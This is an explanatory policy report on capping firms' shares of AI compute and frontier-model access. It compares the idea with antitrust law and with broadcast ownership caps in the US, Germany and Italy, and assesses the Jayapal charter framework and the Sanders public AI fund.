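# Ownership caps and concentration limits on AI compute and access to frontier models

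## What an ownership cap is and what it would limit in AI

An ownership cap forbids any one company from owning or controlling more than a set share or number of something. The United States has had caps on television stations, and Texas has one on power plants. In AI, a cap could apply to compute, the capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run models. It could also apply to access to frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Searches in early December 2026 found no jurisdiction that caps a company's share of either, so most experience with such caps comes from other industries.

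Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the AI chips in a country have the combined capacity of 10 million H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit). One company owns 2.5 million of these H100-equivalents, or 25%, and the law sets a cap of 20%. The company can comply by selling 500,000 to other firms. If it scraps chips instead, it has to scrap 625,000, because scrapping also reduces the country's total. It can also stop buying and wait until its rivals have built enough to bring the total to 12.5 million. At the cap, the company can own at most a quarter as much capacity as everyone else combined, so it can grow only as fast as they do in percentage terms.

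### Four designs

Texas adopted a cap on market share when it opened its electricity market to competition. Under the Texas Utilities Code's *Limitation of Ownership of Installed Capacity* (1999), a power generation company may not own and control more than 20% of the generating capacity that is in a power region or can deliver electricity to it. The regulator includes the capacity of affiliated companies, so a parent company cannot avoid the cap by splitting its plants among subsidiaries. The cap applies to what plants could produce rather than what they sell. This makes it a useful model for AI compute, since chips also have a capacity whether or not anyone is using them. The US communications regulator, the FCC, based its cap on television ownership on potential audience instead. In August it voted to repeal that cap, which had limited each owner's national reach to 39% of households (FCC,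 2026).

A cap can also limit the number of assets one owner may hold. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has described the FCC's strict limits on the number of television and radio stations per owner. In July 2025 the court struck down one of these limits, a rule against owning more than one of the four most-watched television stations in a market, but left the radio limits standing, according to TV Technology's *U.S. Appeals Court Vacates FCC's Top-Four Station Ownership Rule*. A numerical limit is easy to check because the regulator counts one company's holdings and doesn't have to estimate the size of the market, but it would fit AI badly. A limit of five data centres would allow five giant campuses and forbid six small ones. A limit of two million H100-equivalents would avoid that problem but would become tighter every year as the industry grew.

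Structural separation is a ban on owning businesses at two stages of a supply chain. The Texas Utilities Code also imposes one, barring owners of power plants from owning the transmission and distribution lines that carry the electricity, with small exceptions. But the law still allows a generation company to be an affiliate of the company that owns the lines, and relies on a code of conduct to keep their dealings at arm's length. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Representative Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet introduced as a bill, that would let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Separation doesn't limit size, so a company could own every data centre in the country as long as it owned no models.

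The remaining design limits how much of a company one investor may own, for instance 10% of the shares, in order to limit that investor's influence. A cloud company with a large stake in an AI developer may have a seat on its board and a reason not to compete hard against it, even if the cloud company counts none of the developer's assets as its own. The searches found no equity limit written for AI companies. Jayapal's framework comes closest, with a ban on cross-equity stakes, in which companies hold shares in one another.

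### How a cap differs from competition law

US competition law allows a company to have a monopoly, charge high prices or pursue a monopoly by aggressive methods, according to the Federal Trade Commission's guidance to businesses. A company breaks the law when it gains or keeps its monopoly by unreasonable methods, an offence called monopolisation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law*, enforcers assume that a company's monopoly status matters only so far as its actions may affect competition. A cap would apply regardless of conduct, so a company that reached a 25% share by building better data centres than its rivals would breach a 20% cap just as a company that cheated would.

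Merger review considers size, but only when companies combine. The Department of Justice and the FTC use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market and runs up to 10,000. They presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. If a company with 28% of a market buys one with 4%, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, or 2 × 28 × 4 = 224 points, and the merged company has 32%, so the presumption applies. The companies can try to rebut it, and they can also argue that the target would otherwise fail, a defence in the 2023 guidelines that Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) treats as current.

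If the company with 28% reached 32% by ordering more chips rather than by buying another company, there would be no merger to review. A 30% cap would apply in both cases.

Some deals between companies also fall outside merger review. Mondaq's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) describes arrangements in which a large company hires a start-up's leaders and takes a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Companies need not notify US regulators of many of these arrangements, because the notification rules cover purchases of shares, assets and similar interests. Nvidia's $20 billion arrangement with the chip start-up Groq became the focus of the debate over such deals. A share cap would not automatically apply to them either, since a licence does not transfer ownership of any chips.

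A legislature can combine the two tools. The Texas Utilities Code requires generation companies to seek approval for a merger that would give them more than 10% of a region's capacity, and the regulator must approve it unless the merger would breach the 20% cap. The same law provides that a high share in a market open to competition is not in itself an abuse, so the cap does not imply wrongdoing.

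Whether a fixed limit is better than case-by-case enforcement depends on how much weight one gives to the reason a company grew. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, argues for rules set in advance because antitrust suits can take years, they come after the conduct, and courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over forty years. Its proposed tools include structural separation and duties to serve all customers on equal terms. The economist Carl Shapiro, whose argument Akimitsu (2026) reviews in *Artificial Intelligence*, holds that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because efficient firms also win share. Courts can take that into account, but the drafters of a cap would have to write in exceptions, and each exception would bring back some of the delay the cap was supposed to avoid.

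### How a cap differs from a limit on computation

An absolute limit on training would forbid anyone from training a model with more than a fixed number of calculations, in order to restrict the most powerful models, whoever builds them. It would apply equally to a company with 1% of the world's chips and one with 40%, and the larger company could keep its 40%. Under a share cap, by contrast, total compute could grow tenfold, and the largest training run could grow with it, as long as no owner exceeded its permitted share. The two rules therefore address different concerns, and a government could adopt either without the other.

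Perticone's *Bernie Sanders Has His Eye on AI* describes Senator Sanders's bill for a moratorium on new AI data centres. The moratorium would also be an absolute limit, but on construction instead of training. It might well protect the shares of the companies that already have data centres by stopping newcomers from building them.

Lawmakers also use training computation thresholds to decide which models a rule covers. LawAI, a legal research institute, defends these thresholds as an imperfect but clear and measurable test, and stresses that lawmakers must keep them up to date. A developer can legally cross a threshold but then has extra duties.

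### The supply chain from chips to applications

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations over data. Running the finished model, which is called inference, takes further computation for each request. Most of this work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once and were first designed for images. Nvidia designs most of them. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* put Nvidia's share of the GPU business for AI at between 80 and 95%. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines that print the smallest chips. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips.

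The buyers install the chips in data centres, which supply power, cooling and network connections. The largest data-centre owners are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five US hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. All except Meta run large cloud businesses, renting out part of their capacity over the internet.

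A frontier developer, a company that trains frontier models, can rent chips from cloud companies instead of owning many itself. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute this way. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's.

A developer with a finished model can publish it for download, often through a website called a model hub. Businesses can then run the model themselves and alter it. Or the developer can keep the model on servers it controls and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. A business that builds on a proprietary model must use the API, and the developer sets the price and terms. The last link is the application, such as ChatGPT, which is the part most people see.

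Concentration varies widely along this chain. Akimitsu calculated an HHI of about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 1,410 for cloud platforms, both below the 1,800 threshold in the US merger guidelines. The figure is 4,174 for the high-speed memory in AI chips, 8,100 for advanced chip packaging and 10,000, a complete monopoly, for the most advanced lithography machines. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized firms: nearly nine for model use, about seven for cloud and little more than one for packaging. Akimitsu concludes that the worst bottlenecks are in foreign or state hands, beyond the reach of US antitrust. A US ownership cap would have much the same limitation.

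A cap could still limit firms at the cloud or model stage even if the HHI is low. A market with one firm at 30% and seventy firms at 1% each has an HHI of only 970, but its largest firm would be well over a 20% cap.

### What "control" can mean

One company can operate at most stages of the AI supply chain. Google designs AI chips, owns them, rents some to other developers, trains its own models and decides who may use those models. Amazon rents out computing infrastructure, offers a range of AI models through its Bedrock service and develops its own Nova models, as Broadband Breakfast notes. Anthropic competes with both companies and runs its models on chips they own.

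It is hard to say whose share a rented chip belongs to, because the cloud company owns it and can decline to renew the contract, but the developer decides what it computes in the meantime. Suppose that company A owns 30% of all AI compute and rents two thirds of it to developer B, which owns none. A then uses 10% of all compute and B uses 20%. A would exceed a 25% cap on ownership, neither would exceed a 25% cap on use, and only B would exceed a 15% cap on use. The Texas Utilities Code leaves some room for counting by use. It lets a power company over the limit propose selling the right to its capacity to an unaffiliated buyer for at least four years while keeping the plant.

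Contracts can also give a company control over compute it does not own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, warns that exclusive agreements can keep rivals from getting the compute they need.

A model's developer usually controls access to it, even if the developer owns few chips, but governments can override that control. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

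### The law in late 2026

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) discusses US measures including chip export controls, reports of safety incidents and audits of developers. None of these limits a company's share of compute or model access.

The European Union has come closer with its Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on large platforms it calls gatekeepers. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) set out the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers, even though neither meets the Act's numerical thresholds. One of the Commission's reasons was the two companies' AI tools and partnerships. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU's tech* explains that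 designation would give them six months to comply with rules that require them to work with rival services and restrict them from locking in customers and favouring their own products. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reported that the decision was still pending in early December and put the two companies' combined share of the European cloud market at 55%. The duties would not cap that share, so the companies could comply fully and still raise it to 70%.

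## What happened to ownership caps in television

Regulators have more experience with ownership caps in television than in almost any other industry, and they have measured ownership in several ways. The United States counted the households a company's stations could reach, Germany measured how much people watched the company's channels, and Italy counted the channels.

### The American cap from 1941 to 2004

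The FCC licenses US broadcast stations. In 1941, when television had barely begun, it barred anyone from owning more than three television stations. It raised the limit to five in 1944 and seven in 1954. Its aims for the limit were competition, a diversity of viewpoints, and localism, its term for programmes that serve each station's community.

By 1984 the FCC thought that cable and the growing number of stations had made the limit unnecessary, so it raised the limit to twelve stations and planned to abolish it after six years. Congress quickly blocked the phase-out, according to *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026), the dissent from this year's repeal. In 1985 the FCC kept the limit of twelve and added a second one, under which a company's stations could reach no more than 25% of the country's television households. According to the FCC's *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of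 the Commission's Rules* (2026), the July draft of the repeal order, the limit on reach was meant to stop a company from buying its twelve stations in the twelve largest cities, and the limit on numbers was meant to stop it from buying up small markets very quickly.

In 1996 Congress told the FCC to raise the cap from 25% to 35%, drop the limit on the number of stations a company could own, and review its ownership rules every two years. The FCC kept the 35% cap at its first review. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Washington, which had rejected a cap on cable subscribers the year before, found that the FCC had not shown how the 35% cap served any of the agency's three aims.

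The FCC's response in 2003 changed the purpose of the cap. It concluded that localism still required a cap, though competition and diversity no longer did. The big networks (ABC, CBS, Fox and NBC) own stations in some cities and elsewhere rely on affiliates, which are stations with other owners that carry the network's programmes. A network that could buy a station in every city would not need affiliates. As long as networks need them, affiliates have some bargaining power and can, for instance, drop a network show to cover a local story. The FCC thought a 45% cap would preserve enough of that power. Congress disagreed, and in January 2004 it directed the FCC to set the limit at 39%, where it has stayed since.

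However, the cap applied to every owner of commercial stations, not only the networks. A company that owned only affiliates faced the same 39% limit, although the cap was meant to protect affiliates.

### The UHF discount

The FCC calculates a company's reach by adding up the television households in every market where the company has a station and dividing by the national total. It counts each market once, however many stations the company owns there, and includes households that never watch those stations.

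The cap has one large exception, the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) discount. In 1985 the FCC decided to count only half the households in a UHF station's market, because analogue UHF stations reached fewer viewers than very-high-frequency (VHF) stations. A company with only UHF stations could therefore reach 78% of households under a 39% cap.

Full-power stations finished switching to digital broadcasting in 2009, and the FCC has since found that UHF channels carry digital signals at least as well as VHF channels. It abolished the UHF discount in 2016, which cut the maximum reach of a UHF owner from 78% to 39%. Eight months later, under a new chairman, it restored the discount, reasoning that it could not change the discount without also reconsidering the cap. A court dismissed a challenge to that decision in 2018 because the challengers lacked standing to sue.

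The discount made a great difference to Nexstar, the largest owner of US stations, which agreed in August 2025 to buy its rival Tegna for $6.2 billion. Common Dreams' *Coalition Files Emergency Motion to Stop Trump FCC From Unleashing Media Consolidation* quotes Free Press, a campaign group opposed to the deal, as saying the combined company would reach 80% of households. The companies put the figure at 54.5% with the discount. These numbers imply that about 51% of households are in markets where the company would have only UHF stations and 29% are in its other markets, since 29 plus half of 51 is 54.5.

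The FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of TEGNA Inc* (2026), the order that approved the deal, emphasised a third figure. After selling six stations, Nexstar would own 259 of the country's 1,777 full-power stations, or just under 15%. That figure is accurate, but it gives a station in Dallas the same weight as one in San Angelo, Texas. None of the three figures measures viewing. The broadcasters' trade association told the FCC that in any given minute of 2024, even in prime time, fewer than 10% of Americans were watching broadcast stations.

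National reach also doesn't measure concentration within a city. The merger would give Nexstar more than two full-power stations in over twenty markets, and the extra stations would add nothing to its national reach. A separate local rule covers those cases, and Nexstar needed waivers of it too.

### The waiver of March 2026

Even with the discount, 54.5% was far over the cap. On 19 March 2026 the head of the FCC's Media Bureau approved the merger and waived the cap, without a vote by the commissioners. FCC rules allow a waiver for good cause, if special circumstances justify an exception and the exception serves the public interest.

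The bureau used the FCC's 2003 reasoning to reach the opposite result. It argued that if the cap exists to protect affiliates from the networks, applying it strictly would defeat its purpose, because a larger owner of affiliates can bargain harder with Disney, Comcast, Paramount and Fox. The networks had also become less dependent on affiliates because they could reach viewers through their own streaming services. Nexstar promised to expand local news in nine markets, keep its increase in local programming for at least two years, and offer cable and satellite companies temporary contract extensions at existing prices.

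This argument is reasonable, but it provides no obvious limit on a company's reach. It would support a reach of 70% as well as 54.5%, because every additional station strengthens the owner's bargaining position. It also assumes that a national company with 259 stations will use its strength to support local programming. Gomez thinks it won't, and describes the largest station groups as national companies that increasingly decide what their stations air.

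The waiver was hard to challenge in court. The day after it was granted, cable associations and others asked the full Commission to review it. They also went to the D.C. Circuit, which dismissed their appeals as premature in July in *Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), because the law requires the Commission to rule on a request for review before a court can hear the case. By then Nexstar had owned Tegna for months. The FCC told the court that it expected to act by the end of the year.

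### Who could change the 39%

Opponents of the waiver and the repeal argue that both were unlawful because Congress had set the limit and only Congress could change it. The 1996 law directed the FCC to "modify its rules" to set a limit of 35%, and the 2004 law amended that provision by replacing 35 with 39. The 2004 law does not explicitly prohibit a company from reaching more than 39% of households.

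The FCC argues from those three words that Congress left the limit in the agency's rules, which the agency can modify again like any other rule. In the 2002 litigation, the appeals court called 35% only a starting point and said Congress could have stopped the agency from changing the number by writing the cap into the statute. Two years later, Congress used the same wording again. The waiver order contrasts this with a 2000 law on low-power radio, in which Congress told the FCC to change its rules and expressly forbade it to weaken them afterwards. The FCC took the same view of its powers in 2016, when it had a Democratic majority and wanted to make the cap stricter by abolishing the UHF discount.

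Gomez relies on the rest of the 2004 law. The court had called 35% a starting point because the FCC had to review its ownership rules every two years. In 2004 Congress took the cap out of those reviews. It also gave any company that exceeds 39% by acquiring a station two years to get back under the cap, and it barred the FCC from forbearance, a power to leave provisions of communications law unenforced. Gomez argues that this bar makes sense only if Congress saw the cap as a statutory limit. Broadband Communications Association of Pennsylvania's *Petition for Stay and Injunction Pending Judicial Review* (2026), filed on behalf of cable companies, and a legal paper for the American Television Alliance (2025), a pay-television lobby group, make much the same argument. Tom DeLay, the Republican House leader who negotiated the compromise, says that Congress meant to stop the FCC from revising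 the number.

The FCC has answers to these points. Exempting the cap from compulsory reviews doesn't forbid voluntary ones, the two-year deadline applies only while there is a limit to exceed, and forbearance concerns telecommunications companies rather than broadcasters. The last answer is awkward for the FCC because it implies that Congress banned something that could never have happened. It would also be odd for Congress to create a permanent duty to sell stations that exceed a limit, yet let the agency abolish that limit. But Congress was told in 2002 how to make it clear that the number was fixed, and it did not follow that advice. No court has yet decided the question.

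### The repeal and the lawsuits

On 6 August 2026 the FCC voted 2–1 to repeal the cap, with Chairman Brendan Carr and Commissioner Olivia Trusty in favour and Gomez against. The agency argued that streaming services reach over 80% of US adults with no cap on their size, and that it could judge each merger on its merits. The cap remains formally in force until the repeal takes effect on 11 January 2027 (Federal Register, 2026).

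Removing the cap will shift more of the burden of proof to a merger's opponents. Until now, a company over the 39% cap had to show why it deserved an exception. Under the final order, opponents must show that the particular deal would cause harm, and must compare the deal with what would realistically happen without it rather than with an ideal market, according to Mondaq's *FCC Eliminates National Television Audience Reach Cap* (2026).

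The evidence of harm is disputed, especially on the fees that cable and satellite companies pay stations for permission to carry them. DirecTV, which pays these fees, gave the FCC a study by the economist Allan Shampine of its confidential data from 2023 and 2024. The study found that among stations affiliated with the four big networks, those in larger groups charged more, and Shampine called the effect of group size very significant economically. Jay Ezrielev, an economist whose analysis the broadcasters submitted, replied that the study left out market size and did not prove that group size caused the higher fees. Shampine answered that Ezrielev had no evidence that market size would change the result. The FCC's July draft called the evidence conflicting and noted that Univision has the third-largest reach of any station owner but seems to get much lower fees than some groups with less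 reach. That is a good reason to doubt that reach measures bargaining power, but it doesn't show that Nexstar's growth is harmless.

In late November a coalition of unions and nonprofit groups, including Free Press and the NewsGuild, asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to overturn the repeal and suspend it in the meantime. Common Dreams' *Coalition Challenges Trump FCC Repeal Intended to Further Entrench Corporate Media Consolidation* reports that the cable associations have filed their own challenge. Mathur-Ashton (2026) also reported the coalition's petition in *Advocacy Orgs Sue Over Tossed FCC Ownership Cap* on 30 November.

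So far, only an antitrust suit has held back the Nexstar merger. DirecTV and eight state attorneys general sued in federal court in California. Judge Troy Nunley issued a temporary order in late March and a preliminary injunction in April, by which time the deal had closed, as TV Technology's *Nexstar to Appeal Preliminary Injunction Blocking Tegna Deal* reports. Nexstar owns Tegna but must keep Tegna's assets separate, run its stations independently and leave their relationships with cable and satellite companies unchanged. The suit does not depend on the cap and would continue if the courts upheld the repeal.

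Nexstar appealed in May. It argues that the separation has cost it tens of millions of dollars, and that the judge froze a nationwide business over complaints about a fraction of its markets, according to TV Technology's *Nexstar to 9th Circuit*. Three Ninth Circuit judges heard the appeal on 17 November, when thirteen states were suing (Jacobson, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Considers Nexstar/TEGNA Merger Appeal*). *9th Circ. Probes Nexstar Plan To Carve Out Tegna Stations* (Clough, 2026) reports that the judges asked how Nexstar could keep Tegna's stations separate in 31 markets while merging the rest. News searches in early December found no ruling. The trial is due to begin in early July 2027, according to Law360's *Nexstar-Tegna Merger Challenge Gets July 2027 Trial Date*.

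### Germany's audience-share test

Germany lets a private broadcaster run as many national channels as it likes, provided it does not gain "predominant power over opinion". Since 1997 the German states' broadcasting treaty has presumed such power when a company's channels attract 30% of all viewing, averaged over a year. A later amendment added a 25% threshold for companies that also dominate a related media market, or whose television channels and other media together have as much influence as a 30% audience share. For the 25% threshold, broadcasters can deduct up to five percentage points from their audience share for carrying regional programmes and giving airtime to independent producers.

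Because the test measures viewing, a company can reach the threshold by making popular programmes. Under the treaty, a company over the limit can be required to give up holdings or accept other restrictions even if it has bought nothing. The FCC, by contrast, applied its cap when it granted or transferred a licence.

The test's hardest case came in August 2005, when Axel Springer, the publisher of the newspaper *Bild*, agreed to buy the television group ProSiebenSat.1. The group's channels had about 22% of viewing, which was below both thresholds. But the state media authorities' commission on concentration (KEK) converted Springer's newspapers into an equivalent television audience. It compared the media by their power of suggestion, their breadth of audience and how current they were, and gave newspapers two thirds of the weight of television. Springer's share of the daily newspaper market,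 about 26%, therefore counted as an audience share of about 17%. Magazines and websites brought the combined total to more than 42%, and the commission rejected the purchase in January 2006.

The result hardly depended on the weight of two thirds, which looks arbitrary. With the other figures unchanged, any weight above about one fifth would have taken the total past 30%. The result depended on the commission's decision to convert newspapers at all for a company with less than 25% of viewing.

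Germany's competition authority also prohibited the deal, on separate grounds, and Springer gave up the purchase in February 2006 but continued to challenge the media commission's refusal in court. In 2012 Bavaria's higher administrative court held that the refusal had been unlawful and that the commission had exceeded its discretion. The Federal Administrative Court upheld that judgment in January 2014, almost eight years too late for Springer to get the channels.

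### Italy and Retequattro

Italy's 1990 broadcasting law allowed one company to hold up to 25% of the national channels, and no more than three. Silvio Berlusconi's company, later called Mediaset, had three: Canale 5, Italia 1 and Retequattro. In 1994 the Constitutional Court ruled that this limit was too high to protect a plurality of voices, and in 1997 parliament lowered it to 20%. The 1998 frequency plan provided for eleven national channels, so under the 20% cap Mediaset could keep two.

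The 1997 law nevertheless let channels over the limit stay on air for a transitional period, as long as they also broadcast by satellite or cable. The law set no end date for this period, which would last until the regulator judged that enough households had satellite or cable. Retequattro went on broadcasting. In July 1999 a new company, Centro Europa 7, won a licence for a national channel but received no frequencies, because the existing channels were using them.

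In November 2002 the Constitutional Court imposed a deadline of 31 December 2003. Berlusconi was by then prime minister. Parliament passed a law that would have let Retequattro stay on air, but President Carlo Azeglio Ciampi refused to sign it. On 24 December 2003 the government issued an emergency decree that kept the channel on air. A revised law followed in 2004. It kept the 20% limit but included digital channels in the total. Once there were fifteen channels to count, a company could have three, so Mediaset did not have to give up any.

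In January 2008, the European Union's Court of Justice found that EU law did not allow Italy to leave a licensed broadcaster without frequencies in this way. Centro Europa 7 got frequencies in 2009, ten years after winning its licence, and Retequattro never went off the air. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Italy to pay Centro Europa 7 €10 million. The Court of Justice later ruled against a different Italian media limit in a case brought by Vivendi.

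### Measurement, waivers and political durability

A percentage in a cap means little without the counting rules, which are easier to change unnoticed. Italy kept its 20% cap but made room for a third channel by enlarging the total used to calculate it. The FCC kept its 39% cap but let companies reach twice as many households through the UHF discount, whose technical basis had disappeared in 2009. A cap on AI compute would need a similar conversion between old and new chips, and chips change much faster than television transmitters. The American experience suggests that each conversion factor should expire unless the regulator justifies it again. The German commission's weighting had a clearer rationale than the UHF discount had after losing its technical basis, but the treaty did not specify any weights, so the commission had to defend its method in court for years.

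Exceptions weakened the caps as much as the counting rules did. Retequattro's exception had no end date until a court set one, and Nexstar's took effect before any court could review it. A cap could avoid both problems if every exception had a fixed end date and courts had time to review it before any deal that needed it could close. This would make some harmless deals slower and more expensive.

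None of this would protect a cap from a government that wants to get rid of it. Congress intervened when the FCC tried to abolish its limit in 1984 and again when the agency raised the limit in 2003, but by early December it had not reversed the 2026 repeal. In Italy, the head of the government that issued the decree also controlled the company that benefited. Germany's test has lasted longest in its original form, partly because all sixteen states must agree to amend the treaty. They kept the 30% threshold in a new treaty in 2020. The need for unanimous agreement also makes the test slow to update, and it is still based on television viewing.

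## Choosing which kind of control to limit

Germany limits a broadcaster's share of viewing because its states worry about one company's power over opinion. A limit on transmitters would have done little to reduce that power. The right quantity to cap in AI likewise depends on the harm to be prevented, and the companies that control AI could do several kinds. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman list extractive prices, discrimination against rivals and outsized influence over information. One company could also gain the means to overpower everyone else.

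### High prices

A company can raise its prices when its customers have no alternative. Developers who need to rent chips can choose only among those offered for rent, so a cap meant to restrain rental prices should limit each company's share of that capacity. A cap on all the AI compute a company owns would also count the chips it keeps for its own work. Suppose the owners of 10 million H100-equivalents keep 7 million for their own work and rent out 3 million. A cloud company that rents out 1.5 million and keeps none would comply with a 20% cap on ownership because it owns only 15% of the total, even though it has half of the rental market. A company like Meta, which has no large cloud business, could exceed that cap without renting chips to anyone.

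AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) warns that control of compute lets dominant firms extract rents from the consumers and small businesses that depend on them. OpenAI and Anthropic also set the prices of frontier models, but they rent almost all their chips, so a cap on chip ownership would not affect them. To limit their power over prices, a cap would have to apply to each developer's share of paid model use.

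A company that reaches a limit on sales has to turn customers away, and the easiest way to do that is to raise its price. Texas avoids this problem by limiting the total capacity of a company's plants and letting the company sell everything they produce. A cap on model use can't work the same way, because a model has no capacity apart from the chips it runs on.

Even a well-chosen measure of share is only a rough guide to a company's power over prices. If all the cloud companies together can supply 100 units and customers want 95, a company with 10 units can charge a great deal even under a 20% cap, because its rivals can supply only 90.

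### Refusal to supply rivals

Anthropic's main suppliers of compute, Google and Amazon, also compete with it. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft hold two thirds of the world's cloud market. All three have their own models, and any of them could refuse to rent chips to a rival developer or offer it worse terms.

When cloud companies also sell models, the risk to an independent developer depends on how much compute it can rent from companies that don't compete with it. Five cloud companies with 20% of the market each would all comply with a 20% cap, but if all five also sold models, the developer could rent only from competitors. A cloud company with 50% of the market that sold no models would breach the cap. It might overcharge developers, but it would gain nothing by driving them out of business.

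A cap on model use would do no better. A cloud company whose own models have 5% of the market would comply easily, and it has more customers to win by weakening its rivals than a company that already serves most customers. Structural separation addresses this motive directly. A duty to serve everyone on equal terms would be a milder alternative.

The same harm can occur one stage further along, when a developer denies API access to a business whose application competes with its own. The developer may own no chips, so the relevant quantity is its share of access to models good enough for the application.

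### Influence over what people read and believe

A company's influence over opinion depends on how many people rely on its models for news, facts and advice, and how heavily. Compute is a poor measure of this because a team of software engineers can use more chips than thousands of people asking about an election. Revenue is little better because it leaves out free users. Reach, the number of people who have access to a model, would overstate the influence of an assistant that comes with every phone if most owners ignore it, just as the American television cap counted households that never watched a station.

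Germany's audience share test is a closer precedent, but a regulator should count use per underlying model rather than per application. Ten news applications with ten different owners may all pass on answers from one model, and if its developer has trained a political slant into it, all ten will carry that slant. The regulator would also have to decide how much a question about vaccines counts compared with a request for a recipe. The German commission's weights for newspapers and magazines led to eight years of litigation, and weights for types of AI use would be harder to defend.

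### The means to overpower others

Some researchers fear that a company, or a few people at the top of one, could use advanced AI to seize power. They could do this without selling anything. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how US export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models from the public in June. Anthropic still had both models. A company that chose to keep its best model for itself would have a 0% share of that model's public use, so a cap on model access wouldn't address this danger.

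The relevant quantity is the compute a company can direct, whether it owns or rents the chips, including those it uses for research and other internal work. A cap on ownership would miss developers that rent. A company's share of all compute is a more natural measure than an absolute amount, because its ability to overpower others depends on how far ahead of them it is. But compute is only one source of a lead. A company with 15% of all compute and much better training methods could be ahead of one with 30%.

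### Jayapal's charter framework

The two main proposals in Congress would change which businesses a company may own, or who owns the company, rather than limit any of these quantities.

Representative Jayapal released her framework, the National AI Charter Act, on 1 October 2026 and has not yet introduced it as a bill. Every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. According to Broadband Breakfast, a company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and charters would need reapproval every ten years. A chartered company would have to choose between AI infrastructure and AI systems, and it could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking. The framework would also ban cross-equity stakes, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals.

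On 1 December Rep. Jayapal said that her plan would require Amazon Web Services to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Amazon has its headquarters in her Seattle district. Saxena compares the plan to the separation of commercial and investment banking after the crash of 1929. Congress repealed most of that separation in 1999.

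Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026) adds the aim of keeping AI out of the core internet platforms that everyone uses. In her article *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), she predicts that her proposed federal charter would let more responsible alternative models emerge.

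The split is well suited to preventing refusal to supply. If Amazon sold off its Nova models, it would no longer have a reason to favour them over Anthropic's. The ban on cross-equity stakes is necessary because a cloud company could otherwise sell off its own models, buy a stake in one developer and favour that developer instead. The ban on search and social media would also somewhat limit influence over opinion, since a company could not put its model in front of everyone who uses its search engine. But an assistant with no search engine behind it could still attract 80% of users, and the split would not change Amazon Web Services' share of the cloud market.

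The split would also affect companies that have never been in a position to refuse anyone. Meta would have to give up either its data centres or its models, although it rents little compute to rivals. Frontier developers could no longer end their dependence on cloud companies by building their own data centres. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company" or specify how its rules would apply to different corporate structures, so it is unclear whether a developer could keep even a small research cluster.

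### Sanders's public fund

U.S. Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would require companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics to issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half of each company. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

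American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from a think tank that favours free markets, explains the arithmetic. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the fund. An investor who held 30 of the original shares would go from owning 30% of the company to owning 15%. The company would have the same chips and customers as before. If it owned 25% of all AI compute before the transfer, it would still own 25% afterwards. An industry of five equal companies would have an HHI of 2,000 before and after the transfer.

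The transfer would change who can influence the company's decisions. The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose board representatives. Half the votes are enough to block a resolution that needs a majority, but not enough to pass one on their own. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the American people. Unlike a share cap, this might restrain executives who wanted to misuse a powerful model.

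However, the same seven people would then have a say in every large AI company. American Action Forum points out that US antitrust law forbids anyone to serve as a director of two competing firms, because a shared director makes it easier for the firms to coordinate. The bill bars the commission from coordinating competitors, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban when all the representatives have the same goals. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, which would help outsiders spot coordinated votes but not private coordination.

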